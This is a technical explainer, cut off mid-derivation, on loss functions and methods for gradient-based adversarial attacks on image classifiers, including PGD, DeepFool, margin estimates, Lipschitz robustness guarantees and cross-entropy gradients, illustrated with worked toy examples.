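# Loss functions for gradient-based adversarial examples and what they say about distance to the decision boundary

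## What an attack loss is for

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model mislabels it. For example, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) shows a picture of a pig that a neural network labels an airliner after the addition of noise too faint to see. Random noise of the same strength seldom has this effect, so an attacker has to compute the noise. The standard method is to pick a function, called the attack loss, that measures how badly the network is doing on the image, then follow its gradient to increase the loss by changing the pixels and not the network. Several attack losses are in common use, and the choice affects how often an attack succeeds and how large a change it needs.

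The models in question are classifiers. A classifier takes an input x (for a greyscale image, a list of pixel intensities scaled from 0 to 1) and computes a raw score z_i for each class i. This score is the logit of class i, and the predicted class is the one with the highest logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)), where K is the number of classes.

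Softmax takes the exponential of each logit, which makes it positive, then divides by the sum of the exponentials so that the results add up to one. Neither step changes the order of the classes, so the class with the highest logit also has the highest probability.

The three-class example is a toy classifier with two inputs, a and b, and logits z1 = 3, z2 = 2 + 0.5a and z3 = 1 + 4b. At the starting point (0, 0), the logits are 3, 2 and 1, which softmax turns into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The true class is 1, so the classifier is correct at this point.

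An untargeted attack on this point accepts either wrong class, while a targeted attack aims for one the attacker chooses in advance. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the untargeted attack as taking less computation, but often being less accurate, than running a targeted attack for every wrong class and keeping the closest result. Sometimes only one direction of error matters. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of malware detection, where the defender worries about malicious programs that pass as benign and may not care about the reverse.

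Researchers also need to define "slightly", and they mostly do so by measuring the perturbation, the difference between the altered input and the original, with a norm. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. Turning one pixel from black (0) to white (1) is a perturbation of size 1 in both norms. Changing all 784 pixels of a 28-by-28 image by 0.1 has size 0.1 in ℓ∞ but 2.8 in ℓ2. The budget ε is the largest perturbation the attack may use, measured in the chosen norm. Carlini and colleagues concede that such budgets match real attackers poorly, but defend them as precise enough to work with and argue that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

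### Two problems without a usable gradient

With a norm in hand, an attacker can set out to solve either of two problems:

- Fixed budget: find any misclassified point x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.
- Minimum norm: among all misclassified points x′, find the one with the smallest ‖x′ − x‖.

In the three-class example, with an ℓ2 budget of 1, the point (0, 0.8) solves the fixed-budget problem because z3 is 4.2 there, which exceeds z1. Many other points also solve it. The minimum-norm problem has essentially one solution, just beyond (0, 0.5), where z3 equals z1. That solution also settles the fixed-budget problem for every ε, since an attack can succeed only if ε is larger than 0.5. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, run a binary search over ε to find a smallest perturbation using fixed-budget attacks.

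Gradient methods cannot solve either problem directly because the predicted label is piecewise constant. The toy classifier outputs class 1 as b rises from 0 to 0.49, then jumps to class 3 just past 0.5. A function that indicates whether an input is misclassified therefore has zero gradient almost everywhere and no gradient at the jump, so an attacker with a fixed budget has no uphill direction to follow. In the minimum-norm problem, the distance does have a gradient, but following it downhill only leads back to the original input, and the yes-or-no condition does not show where the misclassified points lie.

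Attackers get round this by replacing the yes-or-no question with a smooth function. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, call it a surrogate for the classification error. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, state that maximising the function within the budget should force the input out of its true class. A popular loss can fail to meet this requirement. For the minimum-norm problem, attackers often add the loss to the distance as a penalty and minimise the sum.

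### One step of projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard method for the fixed-budget problem. It increases the attack loss by running gradient descent on the negated loss. Each step has three parts.

First the attacker computes the gradient g of the loss with respect to the input. This takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, much as in training, except that the input varies and the network's parameters stay fixed.

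For a short move δ, the loss changes by about g·δ, the sum of g_i δ_i over all coordinates, where g is the gradient of the loss. The attacker wants the δ of a given size α that makes this sum largest. If α limits the Euclidean length, the best move is along the gradient, so δ = α g/‖g‖₂. If α limits the ℓ∞ norm, each coordinate can move by up to α regardless of the others, so each should move the full distance in the direction that raises the loss, even if its gradient is tiny. This gives δ = α sign(g), which uses only the gradient's sign. *Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks* (Chan, 2020) derives the ℓ∞ rule from Hölder's inequality and the ℓ2 rule from Cauchy's.

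The sign rule also helps explain how invisible changes can have large effects. If the gradient has n coordinates of average magnitude m, the step raises the linearised loss by αmn. That gain grows with the number of pixels, while the ℓ∞ size of the change stays at α. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) makes essentially this argument for linear models and proposes that neural networks are linear enough for it to apply to them too.

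The last part is projection. If the step has left the permitted region, the attacker moves the point to the nearest place inside it. For ℓ∞ this means clipping each coordinate to within ε of its original value, and for ℓ2 it means shrinking the perturbation to length ε. Image attacks must also keep every pixel between 0 and 1.

On the three-class example, the ℓ2 version runs as follows with a step size of 0.5 and cross-entropy loss (minus the logarithm of the true class's probability). The gradient at (0, 0) is about (0.12, 0.36), so the first step goes to (0.16, 0.47), where z3 is 2.89, just short of 3. The second step reaches (0.19, 0.97), which is well inside class 3 and just within the budget. A third step would land at a distance of 1.49 from the start, and projection would pull the point back to distance 1. A sign step from the origin would have gone to (0.5, 0.5), even though the loss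 there is three times as sensitive to b as to a.

Plain PGD requires the user to choose a step size, and a poor choice can ruin the attack. Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with a step of twice the budget and checks its progress at set intervals. If the loss has stopped rising fast enough, APGD halves the step and returns to the best point so far. It also adds momentum, which carries part of the previous move into the next, and the user has to choose only the number of iterations.

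### Scoring an attack

Fixed-budget attacks are usually scored by robust accuracy or attack success rate. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Attack success rate is the share that it misclassifies, but papers differ on which images to count. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 images correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 40 of those. Robust accuracy is 40%. Dong and colleagues divide by the 80 images that the model originally classified correctly, so the untargeted success rate is 50%. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) also counts the 20 images that the model originally got wrong as successes and divides by all 100, so the rate is 60%.

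For minimum-norm attacks, the natural score is the mean or median size of the perturbations found, and a smaller score means a stronger attack. The median is more practical because a few inputs on which the attack finds nothing make the mean meaningless but barely affect the median. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which introduced the term "adversarial examples", already used an average of this kind. On one small network for handwritten digits, perturbations with a root-mean-square change of 0.058 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 0.3, about five times as large, caused errors on only 5% of the images.

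Dong and colleagues tested 16 defended and undefended models and found that changing the budget ε can change which of two defences looks more robust, so they plot accuracy against ε instead of picking one value. Even the whole curve describes a population of inputs. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) gives the example of a hypothetical claim of 90% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, which provides no information about the inputs that are easiest to attack.

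### Why a weak loss flatters the model

All of these scores are biased toward overstating robustness. An adversarial example shows that the model is not robust at that input, because anyone can run the classifier on it and check. When an attack finds none, there may be none to find, or the attack may have searched badly. Measured robust accuracy is therefore at least as high as the true figure, and the perturbations found are at least as large as the true minimum. Carlini and Wagner note that attacks give an upper bound on robustness, while a lower bound requires a proof, which is much harder to get. An attack loss with a poor gradient loosens the upper bound and makes the model look safer than it is.

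Some defences produce this effect by spoiling the gradient, which researchers call gradient masking. The adversarial examples still exist, and Carlini and colleagues note that switching to a different loss function is sometimes enough to find them.

The errors can be large in practice. Croce and Hein ran a fixed ensemble of attacks, including APGD with two different losses, on more than 50 models from published papers. In all but one case they measured lower robust accuracy than originally reported, often by more than 10 percentage points. Part of the difference comes from better step sizes and a more varied set of attacks, rather than from the loss. The same caution applies to a comparison by Cinà and colleagues, who score an attack by how close it comes to the best result of all tested attacks across the range of budgets. APGD on the image dataset CIFAR-10 scored 90.9% in one software library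 and 26% in another. They trace such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss.

Because the bias is always in the same direction, combining attacks is easy. An input counts as broken if any attack breaks it. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, points out that many papers instead compute an error rate for each attack and report the highest. If ten attacks each fool a model on a different tenth of the images, this method gives an error rate of 10%, even though the model fails on every image. Two losses that succeed on different inputs are therefore more useful together than their separate error rates indicate.

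### The loss that was already there

The first attackers used the classifier's existing loss rather than designing one for the attack. Szegedy and colleagues posed the targeted minimum-norm problem in ℓ2 and judged it too hard to solve exactly. Instead, they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the classifier's "associated continuous loss function", which for a softmax classifier is ordinarily the cross-entropy used in training.

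Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method keeps the training loss but simplifies the rest of the attack to a single ℓ∞ step of the full budget, x′ = x + ε sign(g), which amounts to PGD stopped after one iteration. With a budget of 0.25 on handwritten digits, it produced error rates of 99.9% on a shallow softmax classifier and 89.4% on a deeper network. The models were undefended, and the method was meant to demonstrate how linear networks are. Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow, later warned against using it as the only test of a defence.

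Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the one large step with many small ones, started from random points inside the budget, and again climbed cross-entropy. They restarted this attack, PGD, 100,000 times on each of five images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this and related experiments, they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much better maxima. The clustering is good evidence that PGD maximises cross-entropy about as well as a gradient method can, but weaker evidence about misclassification, because a different loss ranks the same points in a different order.

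## Distance to the decision boundary

An attacker who raises a loss assumes that inputs with a higher loss are closer to being misclassified. Testing this requires a measure of closeness that does not depend on any loss. The usual measure is the input margin, the distance in the chosen norm from an input to the nearest decision boundary. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) describes the decision boundary as the points where the classifier's decision is tied, which are the inputs whose two highest logits are equal.

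*Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) defines the input margin as the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, or equivalently as the largest radius within which no perturbation changes it. A minimum-norm attack searches for this value.

The input margin, the distance from an input to the decision boundary, is easy to confuse with the logit margin. The logit gap z_y − z_i is the lead of the true class y over one other class i, and the logit margin is the smallest of these gaps. One forward pass is enough to compute it. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) warn in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* that the two margins are very different and that computing the input margin exactly is intractable for deep networks. Most approximations of the input margin start from linear classifiers, where it has a short exact formula.

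### The linear case

A linear classifier with two classes computes a score f(x) = w·x + b and predicts one class when f is positive and the other when it is negative. If the classifier has two logits, f is the difference between them. The decision boundary is the hyperplane where f(x) = 0. A perturbation δ moves x onto the boundary if w·δ = −f(x).

Cauchy's inequality states that |w·δ| is at most ‖w‖₂ ‖δ‖₂. Any δ that reaches the boundary must therefore have a length of at least |f(x)|/‖w‖₂. The perturbation δ = −f(x) w/‖w‖₂² has exactly this length and does reach the boundary, so the distance is

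|f(x)| / ‖w‖₂.

The shortest path to the boundary is parallel to w and meets the boundary at a right angle. If w = (3, 4) and f(x) = 10, then ‖w‖₂ = 5, the distance is 10/5 = 2, and the shortest perturbation is (−1.2, −1.6). Doubling w and b would double the score to 20 without moving the boundary. The distance would still be 2 because ‖w‖₂ would also double, so the score must be divided by ‖w‖₂ to give a distance.

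For other norms, we replace Cauchy's inequality with Hölder's, |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The same argument then gives a distance of |f(x)|/‖w‖_q. The ℓq norm is called the dual norm of ℓp. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the sum of the absolute values, because if every coordinate can move by up to t, the score can change by up to t|w_1| + t|w_2| + …, which is t‖w‖₁. The dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, because an attacker limited to a fixed total change does best to put all of it on the coordinate with the largest weight in absolute value. In the example, the distance is 10/7, or about 1.43, in ℓ∞, and 10/4 = 2.5 in ℓ1.

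The choice of norm matters more when the input has many dimensions. If all 784 pixels of a small image have weights of equal size, ‖w‖₁ is 28 times ‖w‖₂, so the ℓ∞ distance is 1/28 of the ℓ2 distance. This is why a sign step can change the score a lot while changing each pixel only slightly.

### Several classes

With more than two classes and linear logits, each wrong class i contributes one flat boundary, where z_y = z_i. The region in which the classifier predicts y lies on the near side of all these boundaries at once. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, describe this region as a polyhedron and the input margin as the distance from a point inside it to the closest face. The distance to the face of class i is

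d_i = (z_y − z_i) / ‖∇(z_y − z_i)‖_q,

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the input. This is the gap-to-gradient ratio, and the input margin is the smallest such ratio over all wrong classes.

Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks* that the input margin equals the smallest d_i, even for curved boundaries, as long as each d_i is the true distance to a tie with class i. Each wrong class can therefore be treated separately, even if a third class interferes on the way to a boundary. At a tie with class i, y no longer scores strictly highest, so the input margin is at most d_i for every i. Conversely, at the end of the smallest successful perturbation some class j has reached y's score, so d_j is at most the input margin.

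The class with the smallest gap does not always have the smallest ratio. In the three-class example, with z1 = 3, z2 = 2 + 0.5a, z3 = 1 + 4b and an ℓ2 budget of 1, class 2 has the smallest gap but class 3 has the smallest ratio.

| Wrong class | Logit gap at (0, 0) | Gradient norm of the gap | Distance to the boundary | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | a = 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |

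Class 2 is the runner-up, but its logit rises so slowly that even a full-budget perturbation brings it only to 2.5. Class 3 starts twice as far behind but catches up eight times as fast, and it is the only class the attacker can reach within the budget. The input margin is therefore 0.5. Each gap depends on just one coordinate, so the distances are the same in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

The logit margin can also rank two inputs in the wrong order by distance to the boundary. It is 1 at (0, 0) and 0.5 at (1, −1), where the gaps are 0.5 and 6. But the nearest boundary to (1, −1), a = 2, is at distance 1, twice as far away as the nearest boundary to (0, 0).

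Ngnawé and colleagues give a sufficient condition for the gap and the ratio to agree at the last layer of a network, which computes the logits linearly from a list of features. If every pair of class weight vectors is the same distance apart, every gap has the same gradient norm in feature space, and the distance to the boundary is the logit margin divided by that norm. This result covers only distance in feature space, and how far it carries over to distance in input space has to be measured.

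Elsayed and colleagues relied on a similar assumption to save time. They trained networks to keep the gap-to-gradient ratio large, which requires a gradient for each wrong class. On ImageNet, they used only the wrong class with the highest logit, and found that adding more classes increased computation without improving performance. The shortcut was good enough for training, but using it to measure the input margin in the three-class example would give 2 instead of the correct 0.5.

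Which class is nearest can depend on the norm. Suppose two wrong classes, A and B, both trail the correct class by 1. The gap for A depends on a single pixel, with slope 1, while the gap for B depends on 100 pixels, with a slope of 0.08 each. For ℓ2 distance, we divide each gap by the ℓ2 norm of its gradient, which is 1 for A and 0.8 for B, so A is nearer, at distance 1 against 1.25. For ℓ∞ distance, we divide by the ℓ1 norm instead, which is 1 for A and 8 for B, so B is nearer, at distance 0.125 against 1.

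### DeepFool

The logits of a deep network are curved functions of the input, so their gradients change from place to place and the ratio is exact only for a straight-line approximation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues deal with this by repeating the approximation. Their attack, DeepFool, works as follows:

1. At the current point, compute all logits and the gradient of each logit gap.
2. Divide each gap by its gradient norm and choose the class with the smallest ratio.
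3. Move straight to where that class would tie with the original class if the logits were linear. With g for the gradient of the chosen gap, the ℓ2 move is −(gap/‖g‖₂²) g.
4. If the predicted class has not changed, go back to step 1.

The steps often converge to a point on the boundary without crossing it, so DeepFool then multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02. For ℓ∞, step 2 divides by the ℓ1 norm, and step 3 moves every coordinate by the same amount in the direction of its gradient's sign. DeepFool has no budget or step size to choose.

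In the three-class example, DeepFool needs only one step. The ratios are 2 and 0.5, so it moves to (0, 0.5), and the extra 2% takes it to (0, 0.51), where z3 is 3.04. On a real network, the attack usually needs about three steps. Each step computes a gradient for every class, and Brau and colleagues put the total at about 2CK forward and backward passes for C classes and K steps, or about 60 for ten classes and three steps.

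With one input variable and two classes, DeepFool is Newton's method, which finds a zero of a function by repeatedly subtracting the function's value divided by its slope from the current point. With many input variables, the linearised equation has many solutions, and DeepFool takes the one that requires the shortest step. Numerical analysts call this the normal flow method. An attacker wants the closest zero, but Newton's method can converge to a different one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that DeepFool is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

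The DeepFool paper compared its attack with two earlier ones, measuring the Euclidean length of each perturbation as a fraction of the image's length. On CIFAR-10, with a convolutional network called Network in Network (NIN), the mean was 0.023 for DeepFool, 0.12 for the fast gradient sign method and 0.024 for the penalty method of Szegedy and colleagues, which uses the L-BFGS optimiser. DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image on a laptop, and the L-BFGS attack took more than 50. On GoogLeNet, a much larger network for ImageNet, the mean was 0.0019 for DeepFool and 0.047 for the fast gradient sign method.

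These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and the comparison with fast gradient sign was partly unfair because that method takes a single ℓ∞ step, while these scores are in ℓ2. The method also needs a step size, and the DeepFool paper used the smallest one that fooled the network on 90% of the images. In an ℓ∞ comparison, DeepFool's advantage on NIN shrank from a factor of five to a factor of three (0.008 for DeepFool against 0.024 for fast gradient sign).

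A poor estimate of the distance to the decision boundary can lead to wrong conclusions about a model. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed this by training NIN further on fast gradient sign examples and tracking its robustness with both fast gradient sign and DeepFool. The fast gradient sign estimates exaggerated the effect of the training and missed a loss of robustness in the first round that DeepFool detected.

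Mickisch and colleagues later used DeepFool to measure the distance to the boundary throughout training. In networks for three small image datasets, the average distance jumped after the first pass through the data and then declined, even while test accuracy was still improving. The decline was much weaker under adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples. These distances are upper estimates, as the researchers note. If networks become more curved as they train, DeepFool's error would also change, which could explain part of the trend.

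### What curvature does to the estimate

Two logit gaps, each a function of a single input t, show how the ratio can misestimate the distance to the decision boundary. Both gaps equal 3 at t = 0 and have a slope of −2 there, so the ratio is 1.5 for each.

- Steepening gap: 3 − 2t − t². It reaches zero at t = 1.
- Flattening gap: 3 − 2t + t²/4. It reaches zero at t = 2.

The ratio overstates one distance by half and understates the other by a quarter. Both cases have the same gap and gradient at the starting point, so no calculation from those values alone can distinguish them.

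Repeating the approximation helps only with the flattening gap, where DeepFool moves to 1.5, then 1.95, then just short of 2. With the steepening gap, its first step to 1.5 crosses the boundary and changes the label, so DeepFool stops and returns a perturbation 50% longer than necessary.

With more than one input, the direction can also be wrong. The smallest perturbation must end on the boundary and, where the boundary is smooth, meet it at a right angle. In *SuperDeepFool*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) tested DeepFool on both conditions. When they shrank its perturbations for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the share that still fooled the network dropped sharply only at around 90% of the original length, so DeepFool typically overshoots the boundary.

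The angles were worse. The cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the perpendicular to the boundary should be 1, but it averaged 0.89 on LeNet, a small network, and only 0.14 on ResNet-18 and 0.21 on WRN-28-10, which are larger. A cosine of 0.14 corresponds to about 82 degrees, so on ResNet-18 the perturbation was almost parallel to the boundary where it crossed.

SuperDeepFool adds a projection step to DeepFool. Once DeepFool has crossed the boundary, the attack computes the perpendicular to the boundary there and keeps only the part of the perturbation that lies along it. It then restarts DeepFool from the resulting point and repeats the process until the projected point is itself misclassified. On WRN-28-10, the median ℓ2 perturbation fell from 0.26 with DeepFool to 0.09 with SuperDeepFool. Five other attacks had medians between 0.10 and 0.13, including FAB, which was designed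 to find minimal perturbations and introduced in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019). Judging by the medians, DeepFool's typical distance on this network was at least 2.6 times too large. The older finding that DeepFool and L-BFGS agreed closely on NIN is therefore little evidence that either was near the minimum.

Some evidence suggests that DeepFool's error is smaller where the network is less curved. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured curvature as the rate at which the gradient changes, relative to the gradient's size. On CIFAR-10 it averaged 74 for a normally trained network and between 1.7 and 4.3 for two adversarially trained ones. In their ImageNet tests, DeepFool's median perturbation was 3.4 times SuperDeepFool's on a normally trained network and 1.7 times on an adversarially trained one, though the curvature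 figures come from different networks. On a robust model for handwritten digits, however, DeepFool's median was 5.31 while the best attack needed 1.26, so a model's robustness is not enough reason to trust DeepFool on it.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that DeepFool's steps converge to a point on the boundary, though not necessarily the nearest one, if a boundary point lies close enough to the input, the gradient never gets too small, and the gradient changes slowly enough. Brau and colleagues prove the more useful result that, when the input is close enough to the boundary, its gradient points approximately towards the nearest boundary point and the error in the resulting distance estimate has a known bound. How close the input must be depends on the network's first and second derivatives.

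They use this in a method that computes the gradient of each gap once, then searches in a straight line along that gradient for the first crossing. On the steepening gap, this search would find the correct distance of 1. They also propose a version that needs less computation because it searches only once, along the gradient of the logit margin. In the three-class example, that line leads towards class 2 and meets the boundary at distance 2, while the full version, which tries each class, finds a distance of 0.5.

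### Turning the estimate into a guarantee

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the input margin, but the gap-to-gradient ratio at a single point gives no bound because it can be larger or smaller than the margin. A lower bound, which would rule out every attack below a certain size, requires information about the gradient at every input the attacker might reach.

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, derive one with a small change to the ratio. Draw a ball of radius R around the input, and let G_i(R) be the largest dual norm that the gradient of the gap z_y − z_i takes anywhere inside it. No perturbation smaller than

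min( R, min_i (z_y − z_i) / G_i(R) )

can change the prediction, where the inner minimum runs over all wrong classes.

The proof uses the change in the gap z_y − z_i along the straight line from x to x + δ, which equals the average of ∇(z_y − z_i)·δ on that line. By Hölder's inequality, each value in that average is at most G_i(R) ‖δ‖_p in size, as long as the line stays inside the ball. For z_i to reach z_y, the change must be at least as large as the gap at x, so ‖δ‖_p must be at least (z_y − z_i)/G_i(R). The bound is capped at R because G_i(R) only bounds gradients inside the ball. A larger ball raises the cap but may contain larger gradients, so the best guarantee comes from trying different values of R.

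For the steepening gap, the steepest slope within distance R is 2 + 2R, and the best choice of R guarantees a distance of at least 0.82. The true distance is 1, and DeepFool estimated 1.5. For the flattening gap, the guarantee is 1.16, well below the true distance of 2. The bound uses the steepest slope anywhere in the ball, which here is at negative t, on the side away from the boundary. For linear logits, the gradient is the same everywhere, so the guarantee is exact and gives 0.5 in the three-class example.

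G_i(R) is a local Lipschitz constant. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the guarantee by drawing the graph of the gap inside a double cone with slopes L and −L. The graph has to stay inside the cone, so the gap cannot reach zero at a distance smaller than its starting value divided by L. The paper also extends the result to networks that use ReLU, the function max(0, u), which has no gradient at u = 0.

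A global Lipschitz constant, valid for all inputs, takes less computation because it is computed only once for all images. It gives much weaker guarantees because it reflects the sharpest change anywhere, while a good classifier is nearly flat over large regions and changes sharply between them. In Hein and Andriushchenko's tests on networks with one hidden layer, guarantees from the global constant were on average 13% to 69% as large as those from the local constant, depending on the dataset and training method. They had no practical way to compute the local constant for deeper networks, and they called tight lower bounds for such networks a major open problem.

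*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, presents a version of the theorem that uses a single constant K for all the logits together, which loses further accuracy. In ℓ2, the difference between two logits can change by at most √2 K times the length of the perturbation, so the guaranteed distance is the logit margin divided by √2 K. In the three-class example, K is 4 and the logit margin is 1, which gives 0.18. This guarantee is valid but only about a third of the true distance of 0.5, largely because it combines the small gap of class 2 with the steep slope of class 3.

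The constant K is hard to estimate accurately for a deep network. According to *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023), the common approach is to bound each layer separately and multiply the results. Small excesses compound, so if the bound for each of ten layers is 1.5 times too high, the product is about 58 times too high. Methods that certify robustness this way therefore limit the constant during training and make the certificate part of the training loss. This works for networks built for the purpose, but it is little help in measuring an ordinary network that has already been trained.

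Weng and colleagues proposed a score called CLEVER, which estimates a lower bound on the distance from an input to the decision boundary. It computes the gradient of each logit gap at many random points in a ball around the input, then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the largest gradient norm in the ball. Dividing the logit gap at the input by this estimate gives the score, which is feasible to compute even for large ImageNet networks. In their experiments, the scores were consistent with the sizes of the perturbations that strong attacks found.

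The score is no longer a guarantee, however, because it only estimates the bound from a random sample, which can miss the steepest places. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives an example where the sample misses all of them. Goodfellow put a staircase function, which rounds each pixel to one of 255 levels, in front of a vulnerable network. The rounding barely affects the images, and the network remains as easy to fool as before, but the gradient is zero at almost every point. CLEVER would therefore treat the network's output as constant and give the network a very high robustness score. The theory behind CLEVER excludes functions with jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep ramp. The ramps can be so narrow that any fixed number of samples will almost certainly miss them.

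*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that the score uses logits, which avoids the vanishing gradients of saturated output probabilities, and that it samples many points, so some are likely to fall where the gradient is informative. Both points are reasonable for networks whose gradients vanish by accident in a few places. Neither addresses the staircase network, where gradients vanish almost everywhere, and the reply treats such layers as a separate problem. Goodfellow's other complaint applies even to networks without a staircase. When the sample misses the steep places, the user gets a good score with no warning that it is wrong.

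## Cross-entropy as an attack loss

Cross-entropy, the training loss that the first attackers reused, has a simple form in terms of the logits:

CE = −log p_y = −z_y + log( exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K) ).

The loss is near 0 when the network is almost certain of the true class, and it grows without limit as p_y falls towards 0. The formula has no term for the decision boundary. An attacker who uses this loss assumes that lowering p_y will eventually make another class more probable than y, which is usually but not always true.

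### A mixture of directions

To find the gradient, differentiate the two terms separately. The first gives −∇z_y. The second, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, gives each ∇z_i multiplied by exp(z_i) and divided by the whole sum, which is p_i ∇z_i. Together,

∇CE = Σ_i p_i ∇z_i − ∇z_y.

Croce and Hein collect the terms by class and write this as (p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇z_i. Another arrangement is easier to picture. The probabilities add up to one, so ∇z_y is the same as Σ_i p_i ∇z_y. Subtracting the two sums term by term gives

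∇CE = Σ_{i≠y} p_i (∇z_i − ∇z_y),

where the term for i = y has cancelled.

Each bracket is the direction that increases z_i − z_y fastest, where i is a wrong class and y is the true class. If the logits are linear, this is also the shortest ℓ2 route to the boundary z_y = z_i. The cross-entropy gradient is the sum of these directions over all K − 1 wrong classes, each weighted by the probability of its class. With two classes the sum has only one term, so for linear logits the gradient points exactly along the shortest route to the boundary. With more classes this is still nearly true if one wrong class holds almost all of the probability not assigned to the true class.

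The weights do not generally favour the nearest boundary. Halving a logit gap and doubling its gradient have the same effect on the distance. However, the contribution of class i to the cross-entropy gradient has size p_i times the norm of the gap's gradient, and p_i depends exponentially on the logit. If one wrong class's logit is 3 below another's, its weight is about a twentieth as large (exp(−3) ≈ 0.05), so its gap must be about 20 times as steep to contribute equally. Cross-entropy is therefore biased towards classes with high logits, even if their boundaries are farther away.

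The weights add up to 1 − p_y, so the gradient is also small when the network is confident in class y. PGD rescales every step, so this is harmless until the gradient's values become too small for the computer to represent.

### The step in the three-class example

At (0, 0) the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The direction towards class 2 is (0.5, 0) and the direction towards class 3 is (0, 4), so the gradient is

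0.245 × (0.5, 0) + 0.090 × (0, 4) = (0.122, 0.360).

Class 2 has nearly three times the weight, but class 3's gap is eight times as steep, so class 3 contributes about three times as much to the gradient. One step of length 1, the whole budget, reaches (0.32, 0.95). There z3 is about 4.79 and z1 is 3, so the attack succeeds.

The direction is about 19 degrees away from b, the direction of the shortest path to the boundary. A path along it crosses the boundary after a distance of 0.53, only slightly more than the shortest distance of 0.5.

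The bias can make an attack fail. If the constant in z3 is lowered from 1 to −0.9 and nothing else changes, class 3 is 3.9 behind the correct class, at a distance of 0.975. It is still the nearest wrong class and the only one within the budget, but its probability has dropped to 0.015, while class 2 has 0.265. The gradient is now (0.132, 0.058), which points mostly towards class 2. A full step ends at (0.92, 0.40), where the wrong classes score 2.46 and 0.71, both below the correct class's 3, so an attack that stopped here would not find an adversarial example.

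PGD recovers because it recomputes the weights at each step. The first step raises class 3's logit by 1.6, which multiplies its weight relative to the true class by five, so the next gradient points more towards class 3. With steps of length 1, each followed by projection back to the budget, the fifth step reaches (0.20, 0.98), where z3 is 3.02. Recomputing the weights is one reason to take many steps even when the logits are linear.

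### What the loss value says about the decision

Two thresholds follow from the definition, and between them the loss does not settle the prediction.

If the loss is below log 2, about 0.69, then p_y is above 1/2. The other classes share less than half of the probability, so none can be as probable as y, and the input must be classified correctly.

If the loss is above log K, then p_y is below 1/K. The K probabilities average 1/K, so at least one other class must have a probability above 1/K, which means the input is misclassified.

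For two classes, the thresholds coincide, so the loss determines the prediction except at a tie. For ten classes, a loss between 0.69 and 2.30 does not determine the prediction, and for the thousand classes of ImageNet, this range extends to 6.91.

An example by Robey and colleagues shows that neither threshold can be improved. Suppose there are ten classes, and the true class has probability 0.11, one wrong class has 0.09 and the other eight have 0.10 each. The input is classified correctly with a loss of 2.21, just under log 10. If the true class instead has 0.49 and a single wrong class has 0.51, the input is misclassified with a loss of only 0.71, just over log 2. An attacker who chose the point with the higher cross-entropy would take the first and miss the adversarial example. Robey and colleagues add that the loss of a correctly classified input can be arbitrarily large, but this requires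 the number of classes to keep growing, since for a fixed K the loss of such an input cannot exceed log K.

The reason for the undecided range is easier to see after dividing through by exp(z_y):

CE = log( 1 + Σ_{i≠y} exp(−(z_y − z_i)) ).

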